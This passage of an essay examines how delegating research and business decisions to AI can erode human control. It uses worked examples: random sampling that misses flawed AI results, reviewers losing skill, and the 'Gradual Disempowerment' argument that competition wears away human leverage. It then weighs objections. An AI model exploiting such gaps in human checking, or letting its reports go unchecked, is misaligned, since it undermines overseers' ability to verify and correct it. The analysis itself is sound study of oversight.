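Suppose a research director sets the goal of making a model cheaper to train. An AI system chooses the experiments, runs them, interprets the results and reports that one approach failed in 40 trials while another looks promising. She still controls the goal and the budget, and she can stop the project. But unless somebody checks the trials, she doesn't know whether the first approach failed. If a programming mistake ruined them, she will move her staff to the second approach for a bad reason. Although she will have set the priority herself, her choice will have depended on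 the AI's report, just as an executive choosing from a shortlist written by AI depends on what the AI included.

How much control an executive loses to AI depends on the kind of work. If the AI claims to have made a program twice as fast, she can time the program without understanding all of its code. But a claim that one research direction is more promising than another may take years to check, and priorities depend on claims like this.

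Checking a random sample of an AI's results helps, but it can easily miss serious flaws. Suppose the AI gives an executive 500 results, ten of them seriously flawed, and her staff can redo 25 chosen at random. The sample has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one flawed result. If the staff recognise only half of the flaws they see, their chance of finding one falls to about 22 per cent. They would do better to concentrate on the results that the next decisions rely on.

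In some ways, a laboratory is better placed than the pump maker, because its staff understand AI, many experiments finish within days, and computers can record every step. But a laboratory uses its research to build the next model, which may then do more of the research, so an error that nobody catches can affect the system that people later rely on to find errors. The laboratory's leaders can stop a project, but this power protects them only if they can recognise when to use it, and competition gives them a reason not to wait for a thorough check.

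### Many sensible delegations

People could end up with little say over the overall direction even if every delegation makes sense by itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes this argument about society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on human work and participation. Companies need employees and states need taxpayers, which gives both groups some leverage. If AI replaces that contribution, the leverage weakens. Competition is enough to cause this without any AI system seizing power, because an organisation that keeps people in roles where AI is cheaper may lose to one that doesn't, and changes in the economy, politics and culture can reinforce one another.

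Something similar could happen on a small scale at the pump maker. In the first year, the company uses AI to write its market briefs, which saves the strategy staff weeks of work. The next year it uses AI to forecast sales, so the head of sales makes fewer calls to customers. Then it uses AI to screen acquisitions and stops hiring the junior analysts who used to do the screening and later became its executives. Each change saves money and does no obvious harm.

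Review gets worse when the reviewers no longer do the work themselves. Suppose they catch 10 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 30. In the credit example, review would then stop five errors and still reject about 48 right recommendations. For review to be worthwhile, a missed error would have to cost 9.5 times as much as a wrongful rejection, up from 3.2. The company could reasonably decide that human review was no longer worth paying for, a loss nobody would have counted when approving the market briefs.

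One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that all large organisations already run on delegation. Shareholders delegate to boards, and chief executives depend on thousands of employees whose work they could never check themselves. Shareholders and executives keep some control through hiring, incentives, audits and the law. AI systems might even be easier to control than employees, since a company can test one thousands of times before using it. The argument is strongest where those controls rely on people. An employee can refuse an order or warn the board, and she has interests outside the company, so replacing her with AI removes a check that may not appear in any procedure.

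AI can also give people more control. It helped a Finnish chair look beyond management's proposals, and shareholders could use it to examine accounts they would never have had time to read. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, delegating to them may extend people's control rather than reduce it. This is a serious objection, but it depends on users being able to check that the systems are doing so, and the research director with 500 results cannot easily check.

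The argument is also hard to test, because it predicts a gradual change across many institutions and today's evidence is consistent with more than one outcome. Most executives still use AI for no more than an hour a week, which is far from losing control of their institutions. But the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months at Anthropic, if accurate, suggests that delegation can spread quickly where the technology suits the work.

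Perhaps the most practical objection is that companies can take work back, and there is some evidence that they do. In KPMG's global survey, 49 per cent of organisations had scaled back, delayed or paused their use of AI agents because the expected costs had begun to outweigh the value. Weighing costs against benefits therefore puts some limit on delegation, but it would not stop a company from handing over work that AI does cheaply and well, even if doing that work was how its people learned to judge the rest.
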